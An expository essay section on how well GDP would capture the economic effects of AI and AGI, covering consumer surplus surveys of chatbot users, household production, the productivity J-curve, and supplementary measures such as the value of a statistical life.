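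Kokotajlo's historical parallel is colonialism, a decisive shift in power that someone watching world GDP would have missed. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

A critic replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Someone watching the leading countries would have had some warning. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries' GDP is a better guide than world GDP, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought. Another reader suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which he considered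 significantly better than world GDP but still flawed.

His scenarios show that GDP could give a late warning, but not how likely that is. He also accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. The argument doesn't change any estimate of how much output AGI would add, but it means a flat GDP curve is poor evidence that nothing important is happening.

### Benefits without a price

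Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so GDP includes little of what they gain. Economists call the benefit beyond the price *consumer surplus*. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a companion to GDP that includes consumer surplus from new and free goods, estimated by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service.

In one experiment, 2,885 American Facebook users each received a single offer of between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. The researchers carried out the choice of one in every 200 participants, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly, and checked online whether those who took the money stayed off. The median user wanted about $42 to stay off for a month. By these estimates, counting Facebook's value to users would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2003 and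 2017.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put a similar question to about 1,900 American users of generative AI in March 2026. They offered between $1 and $500 for giving up all AI tools for a month. The average user wanted $124.50, which gives a total of

$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

That is about 0.5 percent of US GDP. Nguyen's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The increase equals about 0.2 percent of GDP (calculated), so including it would noticeably raise growth but not make it explosive. The rise since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

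These totals are much less certain than the Facebook estimate because the offers were hypothetical and a minority of enthusiasts largely determines the average. The median user wanted only about $11, and if every user valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. Twelve percent refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for roughly half of the average (calculated), and their true valuations could be far higher.

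Some of the $172 billion may also be in GDP already. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and if it helps them earn more, their answers may include that income.

### AI used at home

GDP can fall even when people gain. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone with an equally good camera. Spending falls by $200, but the buyer has lost nothing. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the new phone as a better product at a lower effective price. The United States began doing so for smartphones in 2018, but many countries still hadn't when Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote their 2023 draft. They estimate that smartphone improvements would add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in a measure that included these benefits.

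AI used at home creates the same problem. If a family prepares its tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200, the return still gets done, but GDP is $200 lower until the accountant finds other work. Statisticians have always treated housework this way, counting a restaurant meal towards GDP but not a home-cooked one. The omission could matter more if AI lets households do much of the work they now buy from lawyers, tutors and designers. The United States publishes a separate account of unpaid household work, but it leaves out what people produce at home with digital services.

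Trammell notes that better surveys and accounts of household work could fix such omissions. But they wouldn't solve the string quartet problem, which arises even if statisticians know the value of every new good when it appears.

### The productivity J-curve

Before AI makes them more productive, firms have to train staff, organize data and redesign jobs. National accounts treat much of this spending as an ordinary cost, even though its benefits last for years.

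Suppose a firm's 100 workers normally produce output worth 100. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI, so sales fall to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten then return to their normal work and the firm produces 115, so measured productivity rises by 28 percent. The accounts understate productivity during the redesign because they leave out the value of the redesign itself. They then overstate the growth in productivity because they count the recovery from 90 to 100 as a gain, and because some of the output above 100 is a return on two years of unrecorded investment.

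Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after its graph, in which the error in measured growth first dips below zero and later rises above it. They calculated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official one, after adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

The effect may occur mainly in the United States. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) studied listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points in the US, and by much less in France, Germany, Britain and Japan.

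Bounfour and colleagues' method relies on share prices. If an extra dollar of software is associated with more than a dollar of extra market value, they attribute the difference to hidden investment, such as training. A stock market bubble would produce the same difference. When a country's estimate implied negative hidden investment, they replaced it with the average for all countries, which tends to raise the total.

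In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Estevao (2026) notes that GDP may overstate AI's immediate contribution but understate its wider benefits, partly because companies often record the cost of training models as an expense instead of an investment.

Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is moving past the low part of the J-curve. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing a shift from AI experimentation to "structural utility". If he is right, the strong productivity growth he sees in 2025 could partly reflect hidden investment from earlier years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* is more cautious and compares the present with the 1990s technology boom, when labour productivity and TFP also diverged before the full benefits became clear.

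But the J-curve can't explain every disappointing figure. Official figures understate growth only while hidden investment grows faster than the capital stock, and nobody measures that investment directly. People who expect AI to raise productivity can therefore explain weak productivity as the low part of the J and strong productivity as the gain they predicted.

### The case for GDP

Large transformations have shown up in GDP before. World GDP growth rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution, even though many new goods appeared and old ones became cheap. That doesn't prove growth would rise in the same way after AGI, but anyone who expects AGI to bring a transformation with no effect on GDP has to explain why it would differ from the Industrial Revolution.

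Countries also calculate GDP by broadly similar rules, so economists can compare their figures. Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a chatbot would be harder to compare across countries, because the answers depend on income as well as on how useful the chatbot is.

GDP is also the better guide to what a society can pay for. A government can tax wages and profits but not the $172 billion of benefits that chatbot users say they receive, and nobody can use those benefits to build a power plant. A measure that includes them would overstate how far AGI could finance pensions or repay public debt.

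GDP was never meant to measure welfare. The economist Simon Kuznets, who developed the American accounts in the 1930s, warned against using national income that way. Criticism of GDP is strongest when forecasters use it to measure how far technology has advanced or how much people's lives have improved.

### What to add, and at what cost

A measure of living standards could start from how much people value being alive. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. When this value rises, people's remaining years may have become more worthwhile, for example because money can buy goods it couldn't before. The paper mentions the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of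 an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

By this measure, Americans' lifetime wellbeing may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest it roughly doubled. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one used in this estimate, wellbeing fell by more than half.

The other possible additions have costs too:

| Addition to GDP | What it would show | Cost |
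|---|---|---|
| Output of individual goods and services | Growth in things that have become too cheap to affect GDP | No common unit for adding them up |
| Energy use | How fast physical production is expanding | Can fall when machines become more efficient |
| Consumer surplus | Benefits of free or very cheap services | Repeated surveys, with totals that depend on a few enthusiasts |
| Household production | Work that people do for themselves with AI | Surveys of how people spend their time, and assumed prices for unpaid work |
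| Hidden investment by firms | Preparation for AI before it raises sales | Estimates that rise in a stock market bubble |
| Value of a statistical life | Whether people's lives are getting better | Results that a different interest rate can reverse |

Statisticians could publish these series beside GDP instead of combining them into one index, as Stanford's tracker already shows energy use and the capital share beside growth. A single index would need a weight for each series, and small changes to the weights could make slow growth look fast. Separate series would keep the choice of weights visible, but readers could pick whichever series supported their existing beliefs.
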